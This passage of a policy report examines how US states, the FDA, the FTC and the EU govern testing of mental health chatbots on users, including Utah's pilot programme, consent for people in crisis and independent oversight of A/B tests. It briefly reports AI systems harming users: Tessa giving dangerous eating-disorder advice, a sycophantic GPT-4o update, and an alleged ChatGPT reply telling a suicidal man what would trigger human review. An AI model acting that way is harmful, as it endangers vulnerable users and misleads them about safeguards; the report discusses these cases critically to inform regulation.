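In its description of the pilot, the state promises that students will be told they are talking to an AI and what it cannot do. It does not mention telling them that the app is part of a pilot or that the state is using the results to decide what the law should be. It requires parental consent but does not specify whether parents agree to the pilot or only to the app, and it does not mention asking the teenagers themselves.

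Since May 2026, every new agreement has had to specify "any required disclosures to consumers". The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026) added this requirement but left the parties to decide what the disclosures are. The state could insist on a sentence such as "this app is on trial in your school", but the statute does not require it to. The same amendment removed restitution to users from the law's description of what an agreement may cover.

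In *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox*, the Utah Office of AI Policy promises to gather evidence "without using Utahns as the experiment". That is hard to reconcile with a pilot meant to test how well a chatbot recognises teenagers at risk, because the students are part of the test, even if it is a careful one. In its law on mental health chatbots, covered in the next section, the Utah Legislature (2025) follows the usual standard for research by defining scientific research as work that an IRB has approved. The law on pilots does not require IRB approval.

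### What Utah has learned

The office's director, Zach Boyd, told Government Technology that the office had learned a lot in its first year and that ElizaChat was sharing data with the state. But the state's page on the pilot gives no results, such as how many students have used the app or how often it has failed to detect a student in danger.

The second figure would be hard to obtain from alerts alone, because a student the app misses does not trigger one. Clinicians would have to read a random sample of the conversations that triggered no alert. The state's description of the pilot does not mention such a review.

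Most of the later pilots concern medical care, and their published rules are more detailed. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that outside clinicians now review clinical proposals and that companies cannot set their own safety benchmarks. If a severe adverse event occurs in a pilot that diagnoses and treats patients, the company must notify the state within 24 hours and return to full review by doctors.

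One of these pilots, run by Nolla Health, treats mild acne with creams. It excludes anyone under 18, and at first two doctors must approve every prescription. They can switch to weekly reviews of past prescriptions only if they have agreed with the AI at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases and it has never missed a condition that should have stopped it. By contrast, the public description of ElizaChat does not mention a clinician checking its replies to teenagers before or after they are sent. Two doctors could not approve each message, because a chatbot has to answer in seconds, but they could read each of the first few hundred conversations within a day of it taking place.

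A change to the pilot run by Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions, shows what supervision can achieve. Originally the company could apply to move beyond having a doctor check every renewal after 250 prescriptions in total. Now it needs 250 in each group of medicines. By the 3/*n* rule of thumb from the previous section, 250 error-free renewals spread evenly over ten groups could still hide an error rate of

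3/25 = 12% in each group, compared with 3/250 = 1.2% under the new rule.

The state also removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, from Doctronic's list. Utah's Medical Board had raised concerns about how the office was supervising the prescribing pilots. The office does not say whether those concerns led to these changes, but it tightened the terms while the pilot was running, which no regulator did for Tessa.

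A later agreement with Legion Health lets an AI renew maintenance prescriptions for psychiatric medicines such as common antidepressants. The Utah Office of AI Policy again requires human review in phases.

### The crisis app under each law

Take the crisis app from the first section, which has 20,000 users a month and wants to give half of them a new model. Its duties under these laws depend on its size and on what the company says the app is for:

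| | EU AI Act | DETOUR, had it passed | Utah's pilot law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small company, no medical claim | Tell users they are talking to an AI | Nothing | Nothing, unless the company asks for relief |
| Small company, app sold as a treatment for depression | Probably Articles 60 and 61 if the new model is not yet on the market, plus medical device rules | Nothing | Nothing, unless the company asks for relief |
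| Platform with over 100 million users, no medical claim | Tell users they are talking to an AI | Consent from each user and approval by a review board | Nothing, unless the company asks for relief |

The app would need 5,000 times as many users to reach DETOUR's threshold.

If the company sells the app in the EU as a treatment, it must submit a plan, wait up to 30 days for approval and get consent from users in both groups, because those who keep the old model are also part of the test. Anyone who refuses can stay on the old model outside the test. The plan should include a stopping rule agreed with the authority.

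The time limit could be a problem, because detecting a doubling of serious harm takes about 47,000 participants. If a different 20,000 people wrote in each month, 120,000 would do so in six months, and

47,000 / 120,000 ≈ 39%

of them would have to consent. With the extension to a year, 20% would be enough. Many people write in more than once, so the true percentages would be higher. A smaller test that counts dangerous replies could finish easily within six months.

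In Utah, the company would apply for an agreement only if it feared that the app's replies counted as unlicensed therapy. It would have to show that it had the skill and money to run the test, that the likely benefits could outweigh the risks, that it could monitor and reduce those risks, and that the test was suitably small. The state would then audit it. An agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the office can extend it twice, by up to 12 months each time.

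The office could require the company to tell users about the two models and let them refuse, but it could also sign an agreement without these terms. It should limit the number of users at first. If the new model provided therapy to 1% of its 10,000 users during the month ElizaChat has to correct a lapse, 100 people would be affected. A company that is confident its app does not practise therapy, or is willing to risk a penalty, does not have to contact the office at all.

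## How US health and consumer law treats chatbots used for mental health

A company that never asks Utah for an agreement must still obey laws on medical devices, consumer protection and, in a growing number of states, chatbots. These laws apply whether or not anyone describes a product's release as research. Of the three, only device law routinely requires people's consent before a product is tested on them, and most mental health chatbots fall outside it because their makers don't claim to treat an illness.

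### When a chatbot is a medical device

Software is a medical device under US law if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a disease. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) applies this definition to psychiatric conditions and gives "AI therapists" as an example. The FDA judges intent mainly from a company's claims in labels and advertising, so a chatbot advertised as a treatment for depression is a device, while the same chatbot advertised as a friendly companion for stressful days probably isn't, even if half its users are depressed.

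The FDA regards some software as a device but considers the risk low enough not to enforce the rules, a policy known as enforcement discretion. The agency also has a policy on "general wellness" products, which it revised in January 2026. According to *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (Moen, 2026), a tracker kept by an app company, the wellness policy covers claims about managing stress but not a claim to help treat an anxiety disorder.

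Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, told the FDA's advisers in November 2025 that the distinction is flawed because a vulnerable user can quickly go from mild problems to a crisis. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes a chatbot called Ash, replied in effect that existing rules already deal with the main risks of low-risk wellness tools. Both speeches appear in the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). Hull's argument works for an app that teaches breathing exercises, but it is much weaker for a chatbot that will discuss anything, because users decide what to talk about however the company advertises it.

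The chatbot Tessa is an example of how loosely the definition of a medical device is applied in practice. Its developers said that it prevented eating disorders, and the definition covers disease prevention. The FDA does not appear to have acted against Tessa, and it also relaxed enforcement for many psychiatric apps during the pandemic.

### What a trial of an unauthorised device requires

A company that tests an unauthorised device on people must follow the FDA's trial rules, whoever funds the trial. It normally needs approval from an IRB and informed consent from each participant. Since 2024, an IRB has been able to waive consent if the trial poses no more than minimal risk and meets conditions much like those in the Common Rule.

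Trials of "significant risk" devices also need the FDA's permission. These are devices that could seriously harm a participant and that, for example, play a substantial role in treating a disease. The company must apply for an investigational device exemption, and may begin the trial 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency objects. For other devices, the board's approval is usually enough. The company first judges the level of risk, but the board can disagree, and the FDA can overrule both.

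A generative chatbot for depression would probably count as a significant risk, because a user could die if it missed a suicidal message. If the crisis app from the first section claimed to treat depression, its A/B test would therefore probably need the FDA's permission as well as a board's approval and users' consent.

The company might try to use an exemption for consumer preference tests and tests of a modification. This exemption applies only if the test isn't meant to determine safety or effectiveness and doesn't put anyone at risk. Comparing two button colours would qualify. A company could meet the first condition by measuring ratings and return visits instead of harm, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, so the exemption would depend almost entirely on whether the test puts anyone at risk. A test of a new language model for suicidal users should fail that second condition.

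### Changes to authorised software

After the FDA authorises a device, the maker generally needs a new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, or that gives it a major new use.

Since late 2022, federal law has allowed an alternative called a predetermined change control plan, in which the company describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what results it will accept. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the company can make those changes without applying again. The final guidance on such plans for AI dates from August 2025.

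If Tessa had been an authorised device, a plan might have covered edits to its prewritten replies but probably not the generative feature, so Cass would have needed a new authorisation before turning it on.

Many chatbots also depend on a language model that another company can update. In August 2026, the FDA asked for ideas on how device makers could detect and respond to such updates, such as through contracts or technical controls, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

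Experts disagree about who should check a system that keeps changing. Nicholas Jacobson, who led the Therabot trial, told the FDA's advisers that developers should test continuously and the FDA should audit how they do it. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen wanted the agency to examine, before a product goes on sale, the risk that its behaviour will change. He also warned that companies might cite an authorisation as a defence when injured users seek compensation. The two proposals are compatible, but audits will achieve little if the agency doesn't have the staff to read what the chatbots write, and Zuckerman thought it didn't.

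### The November 2025 advisory meeting

On 6 November 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about a hypothetical prescription chatbot, built on a large language model, for adults with major depression who were not in therapy. It then asked about riskier versions. The committee's advice does not bind the agency.

| Proposed use | The committee's view |
|---|---|
| Prescription, for adults with diagnosed depression | Could widen access, but might miss signs of danger or give unsafe advice |
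| Sold over the counter to people already diagnosed | Worth considering only for mild depression, with evidence as strong as for supervised use |
| Over the counter, diagnosing and treating depression by itself | Substantially greater risk, since AI could not yet reliably assess severity or detect suicidality |
| The same, for several conditions involving sadness | The highest risk of all |
| Patients aged 21 or younger | Much stronger evidence and continuous oversight by clinicians, with strong discomfort about any over-the-counter use |

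The committee wanted trials with better controls than a waiting list, which Therabot's trial had used. It also wanted developers to report how often a chatbot misses a dangerous situation.

Members also asked that trials exclude fewer people than most have so far, so that participants would resemble real patients. The committee proposed starting with clinician supervision and reducing it in steps, which is a reasonable way to include people at risk of suicide later.

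### The position in late 2026

GAO, Congress's audit office, confirmed in a *Science & Tech Spotlight* on 20 November 2026 that the FDA had still not authorised any chatbot for mental health care. Two companies advertise that their chatbots have a designation for faster review, but the designation does not guarantee authorisation. In September, the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries, none of them a generative product for a mental health condition. The FDA has authorised some psychiatric apps that are not conversational AI, including Motivista, which it cleared in July 2026 to treat certain symptoms of schizophrenia alongside care from a clinician.

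GAO reports that almost a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 said they had used a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025. The FDA had not authorised any of those chatbots for that purpose.

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it described as neither guidance nor a change of policy. The paper proposes judging risk by what the software does, from giving information to acting on its own, and by what could happen if someone relies on a wrong answer. Covington points out that the paper does not explain which chatbots count as devices. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the agency received hundreds of comments. Covington thinks formal policy could be months or years away.

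In the paper, the FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the company monitors it closely afterwards. This might bring useful products to patients sooner, and monitoring would reveal harms that a small trial misses. But it would move part of the testing from volunteers who signed a consent form to ordinary patients, who would not sign one because using an authorised product is not legally a trial.

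An FDA pilot called TEMPO lets companies ask the agency not to enforce certain requirements, such as prior authorisation, while they collect data on how their devices perform. The pilot covers depression and anxiety, but only for devices that patients use alongside treatment supervised by a clinician, so it excludes the typical companion app.

### The FTC's powers over chatbots

The FTC can act against a company even if its chatbot is not a medical device. The FTC Act bans deceptive and unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. Leaving out an important fact can be deceptive. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh.

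If a company advertises that a trial proved its chatbot safe, then replaces the model without testing the new one, leaving the advertisement up would be a fairly clear case of deception. A secret A/B test is harder to challenge if the company has promised nothing. The FTC would have to argue that reasonable users would want to know about the test, as Grimmelmann and Henry argued about Facebook's test.

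Unfairness seems to fit a crisis service better, because suicidal users cannot avoid a risk they haven't been told about. But the FTC's longstanding policy is that emotional harm alone does not ordinarily make a practice unfair, although a danger to health or safety can. Offering a model that only made people miserable might therefore not count as unfair, while offering one that gave instructions for self-harm should. The FTC usually learns of a practice after it has hurt somebody, and it generally cannot fine a company unless the company has broken a specific rule or an earlier order.

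The act also mostly excludes genuine charities. NEDA, and Koko after it became a nonprofit, would have had a good argument that the FTC had no power over them, but Cass would not, because it is a company.

In September 2025, the FTC (2025) ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and teenagers. It asked how the companies test for harm before and after release, make money from engagement, and inform users and parents about risks. The GPT-4o update raised the same questions. But the FTC used a power meant for broad studies rather than enforcement, and it does not appear to have published any results.

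A year later, the FTC confirmed a separate investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, 2026). The investigation concerns possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers (Bot Mutiny, *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks*, 2026). In October 2026, the FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Neither the investigation nor the subpoenas specifically target companion chatbots or tests on users.

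### Parental consent for children's data

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires online services to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. It covers services aimed at children under 13 and services that know a particular user is under 13. When the FTC revised its rule in 2025, it said that a company needs separate parental consent to give a child's data to third parties for training AI.

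A parent who agrees to let a company collect a ten-year-old's messages has not agreed to an experiment. But once the company has valid consent to collect them, this law does not prevent it from randomly assigning the child to an untested model.

The law also does not protect teenagers aged 13 to 17. Most participants in Koko's Tumblr study of self-harm were too old for the law to protect. General services have a duty only if they know that a user is a child, so a company may prefer not to ask users their age.

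### What the states require

Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science counted around 100 chatbot bills in 34 states in 2026, of which 16 had become law by the end of July. JCOTS's *Supplementary Report* (2026) notes that many copy a Californian law of 2025. The main requirements would affect a company that secretly gives half its users a new model as follows:

| Requirement | Examples | Effect on the secret test |
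|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI therapy | Illinois | Illegal if the company offers either version as therapy |
| Disclosure that the chatbot is AI | New York, California, Utah | Users learn that they are talking to AI, but not that there are two versions |
| Crisis protocol | New York, California | Both versions need one |
| Reporting to the state | California | The state need not learn which version did worse |

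Illinois has one of the strictest laws. Since August 2025, nobody may offer therapy there through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, and that professional may not let AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients or make treatment decisions. Violators can be fined up to $10,000 per violation. The law exempts peer support and self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy, so a service like Koko might fall outside it. As with FDA rules, developers can also avoid much of the law by changing what they claim their products do.

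Illinois also comes closest to a real consent rule. If a therapist records a session and uses AI to help with notes or analysis, the client must first agree in writing to that specific use. Accepting general terms of service does not count. But the law does not require this agreement for experiments on a chatbot's users.

New York's law on AI companions, the first chatbot-specific law in the country, requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. California's law requires operators to publish a protocol for handling conversations about suicidal thoughts. It also lets injured users sue without waiting for the attorney general to act.

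From July 2027, companies must tell California how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous year. Without more information, this number could mislead, because a chatbot that misses more crises will make fewer referrals and so appear to have fewer users in danger. For example, if 1,000 users of each of two chatbots are in crisis, and one chatbot recognises 90% of them and the other 64%, the companies will report 900 and 640 referrals.

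Utah's law on mental health chatbots, which is separate from the state's pilots, encourages testing by giving companies some legal protection if they file and follow a safety policy. The policy must include testing before release and regularly afterwards, with licensed therapists involved, and must aim to make the chatbot no riskier than therapy with a licensed professional. The law does not require companies to get consent from the users in those tests.

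The JCOTS report recommends risk assessments, incident reports and choices about intimate features to Virginia's legislature, but not consent to being tested on. Its list of common provisions also omits consent. Legislators were responding mainly to suicides and delusions, so they wrote rules about what a chatbot may do to users rather than how a company may test its effects on them. Those rules protect people in both groups of an A/B test, which consent alone would not do. But a new model can follow all of the rules and still be worse than the old one.

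In the think tank report *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) warns that so many state bills could produce a patchwork that complicates compliance without protecting children. Congress could replace the patchwork with a single standard, but had not passed a chatbot law by August 2026. The KIDS Act, which had passed the House by then, would require a chatbot to tell minors that it is not human, give them crisis resources and suggest a break after three hours. The SAFE BOTs Act would block state laws on the same matters. JCOTS's summaries of these bills mention no right to refuse an experiment.

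### Do reminders that a chatbot is not human help?

New York requires a companion chatbot to remind every user at least every three hours that it is not human. California requires similar reminders, along with a suggestion to take a break, for users the company knows are minors. The reminders are meant to make people less likely to depend on the chatbot or believe everything it writes.

These reminders could hurt some of the people they are meant to protect. Someone who confides in a chatbot late at night often knows that it is a machine and uses it because no person is available. Telling them that nobody is there could make them feel more alone when they need support.

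The evidence for this is indirect. In the labelling experiments described earlier, people generally responded somewhat less favourably to replies labelled as AI. But they saw a label on a reply rather than repeated interruptions to a long conversation, and none of the experiments showed that a reminder made anyone more suicidal.

Users may not notice the reminders. At the FDA's meeting, Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association said that people often ignore frequent alerts. Tom Maddox, a committee member, argued that reminders alone cannot overcome people's tendency to trust automated systems, and that regulators may need to limit what chatbots are allowed to do. Reminders every three hours will also miss most users, since even the heaviest user in OpenAI's trial with MIT averaged less than half an hour a day. They will mainly reach people who talk for hours at a stretch, who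 may need them most but may also react worst to them.

Supporters can fairly reply that honesty about AI matters more than a small loss of comfort, especially when some chatbots have claimed to be licensed therapists. Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies in May 2026 over a chatbot that presented itself as a "Doctor of Psychiatry". Anthony Becker, a military psychiatrist, told the FDA's committee about patients whose attachment to AI had undermined their plans to see more people.

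JCOTS recommends a notice that the chatbot is not a person, visible throughout the conversation, and a separate suggestion every two hours to take a break. This seems better than a repeated announcement, because it is equally honest and does not interrupt somebody who is describing a plan to kill themselves. In an emergency, the chatbot should also show a way to reach a person.

A trial with consenting adults could compare a fixed notice with repeated reminders and measure loneliness, time spent with the chatbot and contact with other people. New York requires the reminders, so a company could not lawfully withhold them from half its users there, even with their consent. It could run that comparison with adults in California, or vary the wording of the reminders in New York.

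## Proposed standards for consent and oversight

None of the laws described so far gives people in distress a general right to refuse an experiment. Lawyers, clinicians and campaigners have proposed ways to fill that gap.

| Case | What people knew beforehand | Could they refuse and keep the service? | Who reviewed the test | Who watched for harm | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's news feed study, 2012 | A data policy that did not mention research | No | Nobody independent | Apparently nobody | It ran its planned week |
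| Koko's crisis trial, 2017 | Terms that let Koko share posts for research | No | Apparently nobody; Harvard's board approved only the data analysis | Koko, with one message after five hours | It ran its course |
| Koko's crisis trial, 2022 | A privacy policy and terms | No | Nobody independent; Stony Brook ruled only on its own part | Koko, with a survey after ten minutes | It ran its course |
| Koko's GPT-3 messages, 2022 | At most a general explanation on joining | Only by skipping the reply | Nobody outside Koko | Volunteer helpers and Koko's moderators | Koko's team found the replies sterile |
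| Tessa's generative upgrade, 2022–23 | Apparently nothing about the upgrade | No | Nobody; a board had approved only earlier research | Cass and NEDA, mostly through complaints | A user's screenshots |
| Zurich's Reddit experiment, 2024–25 | Nothing | No | A faculty committee that could only advise | A researcher who checked each comment before posting | Data collection finished; protests then stopped publication |
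| OpenAI's GPT-4o test, 2025 | Apparently nothing | No | OpenAI's staff | OpenAI tracked ratings and usage, not distress | OpenAI released the update, then withdrew it after complaints |
| Woebot's generative trial, 2023 | A full consent form, but not which version they would get | Yes, as volunteers | WCG, a commercial IRB | Software filters and company staff | It ran its planned two weeks |

In the first seven cases, nobody independent of the organisers had both the job of watching for harm and the power to stop the test. Much of the oversight came from public complaints instead. This is a poor safeguard for a crisis service, because people who are suicidal or very ill are among the least likely to write a complaint.

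### Why accepting the terms is not consent

*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat et al., 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025. It cites earlier research showing that people tend not to read terms of service, that privacy policies have become longer and harder to read over more than 20 years, and that the language is often too difficult for users to understand what they are agreeing to. The study did not test chatbot users, but there is little reason to think that people in distress read terms more carefully than other people do.

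Reading the terms would not help much anyway, because most of the clauses that Davidson and colleagues compared are about what users must not do. Four of the five companies prohibit harmful content, including material about suicide or eating disorders, so a suicidal person who read the rules might wrongly conclude that they weren't allowed to mention their own thoughts. OpenAI also states in its terms that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. In January 2026 the company launched ChatGPT Health and reported that over 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness.

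Scott Wallace, a psychologist who builds mental health software and advises companies in the field, argues that a company should have to show that users understood, not just that it displayed a notice. In *The Informed Consent Problem Nobody Is Talking About*, he proposes that users be able to explain in their own words what the system is, and that they know what kind of support it offers, what it cannot do in a crisis, and what happens to their data.

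These requirements concern the product. In an experiment, people would also need to know that chance decides which version they get and that they can refuse. A company could easily check this by asking 200 of the people who agreed, "How did we choose your version?" If 60% answered that the app had picked the one that suited them best, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points, the company would know that its consent process had failed for at least half of the people who agreed.

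### Mistaking an experiment for care

That wrong answer is an example of the therapeutic misconception. According to Wallace, the psychiatric researchers Appelbaum, Roth and Lidz first described it in 1982, when they found that even educated patients did not understand the difference between research and treatment. A doctor chooses a treatment for the patient's benefit, whereas researchers running a trial may assign it at random. Patients who don't realise this overestimate the trial's benefit to them and underestimate the risk.

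*Your robot therapist is not your therapist*, a 2023 paper by the bioethicist Jean-Christophe Bélisle-Pipon and a colleague, extended the idea to people who mistake a product for care. It describes four sources of the mistake: inaccurate marketing, the bond that users form with a chatbot, poor design that leads to bias, and limits on users' autonomy. Someone in an A/B test of a crisis chatbot could make both mistakes, believing that the chatbot is a kind of therapist and that it chose its approach to suit them.

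Bélisle-Pipon (2026) argues in *Fatal deception* that seven lawsuits filed against OpenAI in 2025 show how dangerous it can be to deploy experimental AI to vulnerable people. One alleges that Joshua Enneking, 26, asked ChatGPT what would cause a human to review the conversation, and that ChatGPT answered that it would take imminent and specific plans. He then described his plan to kill himself in detail, believing this would bring help, but nobody intervened.

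If the allegation is true, it is a terrible example of someone relying on a safeguard that did not exist. But no court has ruled on these claims, and all seven complaints cite the 2023 paper, so they do not independently confirm its theory. The wider evidence is also thin. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found only two articles that mentioned the therapeutic misconception.

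Telling people that they are talking to an AI does not necessarily prevent them from bonding with it. Wallace describes a study of 36,070 Woebot users who, within three to five days, rated their bond with the chatbot about as highly as people rate theirs with a human therapist. Woebot was openly presented as a machine, and the researchers thought this might even have helped the bond form. Wallace acknowledges that these users may have fully understood what they were bonding with.

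Bélisle-Pipon wants chatbots to interrupt a user's bond with them during high-risk conversations by stating that they are not human and refusing to validate the user. He also proposes limits on heavy use and having a person take over in a crisis, which is a good idea if somebody is available. A sudden change of tone could feel like rejection to a suicidal user, so a company should test it with volunteers before imposing it on everyone. Users should receive the explanation needed for consent before they form a bond with the chatbot.

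### Whether someone in crisis can consent

To make a valid decision about research, a person has to understand the facts, appreciate how those facts apply to their own situation, reason about the options and express a choice. Nugent, Ballard and colleagues (2019), in *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide*, argue that many suicidal people can do all of this. They point out that suicidal thoughts come and go, so someone who had none at enrolment may have them two weeks later. Studies generally find that psychiatric patients can consent, but they did not report separately on suicidal people.

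Olié, Catanzaro and colleagues (2023) are less optimistic in *The capacity to consent to treatment is altered in suicidal patients*. They interviewed 60 patients with depression, 33 of whom had previously attempted suicide, at two French hospitals. On a standard test of the ability to make treatment decisions, 60% scored below the cut-off for understanding, 53% for reasoning and 30% for appreciation. Patients who had attempted suicide did worse on appreciation, reasoning and expressing a choice, even after the researchers adjusted for the severity of their depression.

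The patients were ill enough to be in hospital, and the test concerned treatment rather than research. All 60 had also given written consent to take part in the study. That isn't necessarily a contradiction, because how much capacity a person needs depends on how much a bad decision could harm them. Answering an interviewer's questions carries much less risk than accepting or refusing treatment for severe depression.

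Many people in this position do want to be asked. At an emergency department in Edmonton, a nurse described a hypothetical placebo-controlled trial of ketamine to 50 patients who had come in with suicidal thoughts or after a suicide attempt. Skoblenick, Hsu and Swainson (2023), in *An Emergency Department Survey on Research Participation*, report that 84% were interested in joining and 96% were interested in a follow-up call a week later. The researchers warn that some may have wanted the drug rather than the study, which would be another case of the therapeutic misconception. Because the trial was hypothetical, patients could also express interest without committing to anything.

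This evidence supports asking people in crisis to consent to a test that could do little harm, in words they can take in quickly, but not relying on their answer alone for a test that could kill them. For riskier trials, Nugent and colleagues recommend checking each person's capacity, excluding people at imminent risk of harm and agreeing a safety plan with each participant before the study starts. They also advise against removing everyone who reports a suicidal thought, because participants would learn to hide such thoughts from staff.

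### Asking before, during or after the crisis

A service could ask people for consent when they sign up, while they are calm. This suits an app that people use for months, but the agreement can become outdated. Someone who agreed in January to "tests of new features" has not really agreed to let an untested model answer them during a crisis in June. The service should name the kind of test and warn users that it may happen when they are distressed. Consent should expire after perhaps six months, and users should be able to withdraw by typing one word.

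Sign-up consent doesn't work for services such as Koko, whose users often arrive in the middle of a crisis. These users need a much shorter consent request: "We are comparing two AI models, and chance decides which one replies. You can say no and get our usual service now." The request can link to the details. The usual service must be as fast and as good as it was before the test, because a choice between an experiment and a week's wait pressures people to agree. The Koko trials showed that a service can give everyone the crisis lines before asking for consent.

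One line can't cover everything in a proper consent form, so this method suits only low-risk tests. It would have been enough for Koko's 2017 trial, in which everyone saw the crisis services first, but not for a new generative model that might give a suicidal user dangerous advice.

Asking for consent after an experiment is better than never asking, but by then people can agree only to the use of their data, not to the experiment itself. The people most badly hurt are the least likely to reply. If a service deletes every record of people who object or disappear, the experiment will look safer than it was. The service should therefore let people withdraw their messages but keep an anonymous count of serious harm.

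### The US exception for emergency research

In 1996 the FDA created an exception for trials in emergencies where nobody can ask the patient. *Community consultation and public disclosure for the Randomized Trial of Sedative Choice* lists the conditions, which include the following:

- the patients' lives are in danger and they need urgent treatment;
- the available treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory;
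- researchers need valid evidence to find out whether the new treatment is safe and effective;
- the patients' medical condition prevents them from consenting;
- the treatment has to start before anyone with legal authority can consent for them.

The treatment must also offer the patients a prospect of benefit. An IRB must approve the trial and, according to FDA's *Guidance for Institutional Review Boards, Clinical Investigators, and Sponsors*, the agency must authorise it in writing. The researchers must consult representatives of the communities that patients will come from, and publicise the trial before it starts and after it ends. They also need an independent data monitoring committee, according to UCSF's *Research in Emergency Settings*. HHS has an almost identical waiver for research that the FDA does not regulate, except that it excludes prisoners, pregnant women, fetuses and research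 on in vitro fertilisation.

Consultation can take a lot of work. For a trial of two sedatives with 2,364 patients in six regions, researchers surveyed 789 patients and relatives in hospital waiting rooms and invited more than 200 local groups to meetings. According to the paper on the trial, this work took almost a year at the coordinating centre and about nine months in the other regions. Social media advertisements for the trial had over 1.2 million views.

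*Feasibility and experience of using exception from informed consent* describes a smaller study that was approved much more quickly, a pilot of oestrogen for injured patients with dangerously low blood pressure. The FDA took 31 days to approve it, and two review boards took 25 and 24 days. The team later informed 47 of the 50 patients or their representatives, on average within a week. The other three had died and the team could not identify them or find a contact. Nobody refused further follow-up.

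Community consultation falls short of consent, although Michigan State University's *HRPP Manual Section 6-9-E* describes the arrangement as one in which the community, in essence, "consents". *Ethical tensions in the informed consent process for randomized clinical trials* notes that consultation does not seek anyone's approval, and that it is often unclear who represents the community. *Clinical research without consent in adults in the emergency setting* adds that researchers do not have to show that their consultation succeeded.

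Most tests of crisis chatbots would not qualify for the exception, even though suicidal users are in danger and Nugent and colleagues think no robust and widely available treatment for acute suicide risk exists. Unlike an unconscious patient, someone who can describe their feelings to a chatbot can usually answer a request for consent. Morris worried that people would leave if Koko asked them, but that is a practical problem, not a medical inability to consent.

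The safeguards are worth copying even where the exception doesn't apply. A crisis app could survey former users who are now well, announce the test on its website, publish the result, and appoint monitors who don't work for the company. Most of the seven cases without proper consent had none of these safeguards, and no case had all of them.

### Who should review a test

The most obvious proposal is to apply the Common Rule to privately as well as publicly funded research, as Maryland's law tries to do. This would still leave out product development, and it could subject more research to overly cautious ethics boards. Nugent and colleagues cite a survey in which 65% of ethics committee members feared that suicide research might increase the risk of suicide, although studies have found that talking about suicide often reduces distress.

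A year before the Facebook study became public, the law professor Ryan Calo argued against full IRB rules for companies because he thought they had to move fast, protect trade secrets and satisfy investors. In *Consumer Subject Review Boards* (2013), he proposed instead that the government or industry commission a report like the Belmont Report on the ethics of consumer research. Each company that studies consumers on a large scale would then set up a small committee of employees with different kinds of training, working under fixed rules. The committee would approve projects clearly meant to benefit consumers with little scrutiny and examine others more closely, such as a study of how long cinema audiences will sit through advertisements before demanding a refund.

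Calo suggested that a strong and transparent board might earn a company some protection from the FTC, and he admitted that companies would try to game the system. A bigger weakness is that his fast track depends on good intentions. OpenAI meant the GPT-4o update to make ChatGPT more helpful, and Cass presumably meant its new feature to help Tessa's users, so a board might have fast-tracked both. A board would do better to sort projects by how much harm they could cause.

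Other proposals also rely on companies to review themselves. Polonetsky and Tene (2021) discuss how companies and charities could approve valuable new uses of personal data when asking people again isn't feasible. That may be reasonable for analysing old records, but in most of the cases here the organisers could have asked and chose not to. Internal reviewers know the product best, and OpenAI's own staff noticed that the GPT-4o update felt wrong, but they needed the power to block it.

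Independent IRBs, such as those that approved the Woebot and Spring Health trials, are outside the company but paid by it. Unless a law or contract prevents it, the company could take a refused plan to another board. Requiring companies to disclose earlier refusals would make this harder. A stronger remedy would be for companies to pay into a common fund whose administrators assign each plan to a board at random.

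An independent monitoring committee would see the results for each group as they came in and could stop the test, since a review done beforehand can't reveal what happens during it. The committee should receive a random sample of conversations directly, because a company that chooses what to send could leave out the worst ones. More strangers will therefore read very private messages, and people should know this before they agree to take part.

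### What people with lived experience can add

People who have been suicidal or had an eating disorder can spot problems that software engineers and even clinicians miss. Sharon Maxwell recognised Tessa's advice as dangerous in a single conversation. SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026) reports that a World Health Organization workshop in January 2026 recommended designing mental health tools together with people with lived experience, including young people. A position paper in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in July also called for patients' voices to be central.

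A panel of ten people cannot speak for every user, though, and people who have recovered may see things differently from people who are still ill. Reading distressing conversations could also harm its members, so a company should pay them properly and let them stop at any time. If the panel can only comment in private, the company can ignore it and still advertise that it consulted patients. Letting the panel publish its objections would be a simple way to protect against that.

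### The AI Psychological Research Coalition's agenda

On 19 and 20 October 2026, psychologists and campaigners met at the University of North Carolina and agreed on a shared agenda, announced in the AI Psychological Research Coalition's *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda* (2026). SmarterArticles lists its seven areas for urgent research:

- mental illness, including crises and deaths;
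- thinking and learning;
- relationships;
- emotions and identity;
- dependency;
- how people come to know things;
- the development of children and adolescents.

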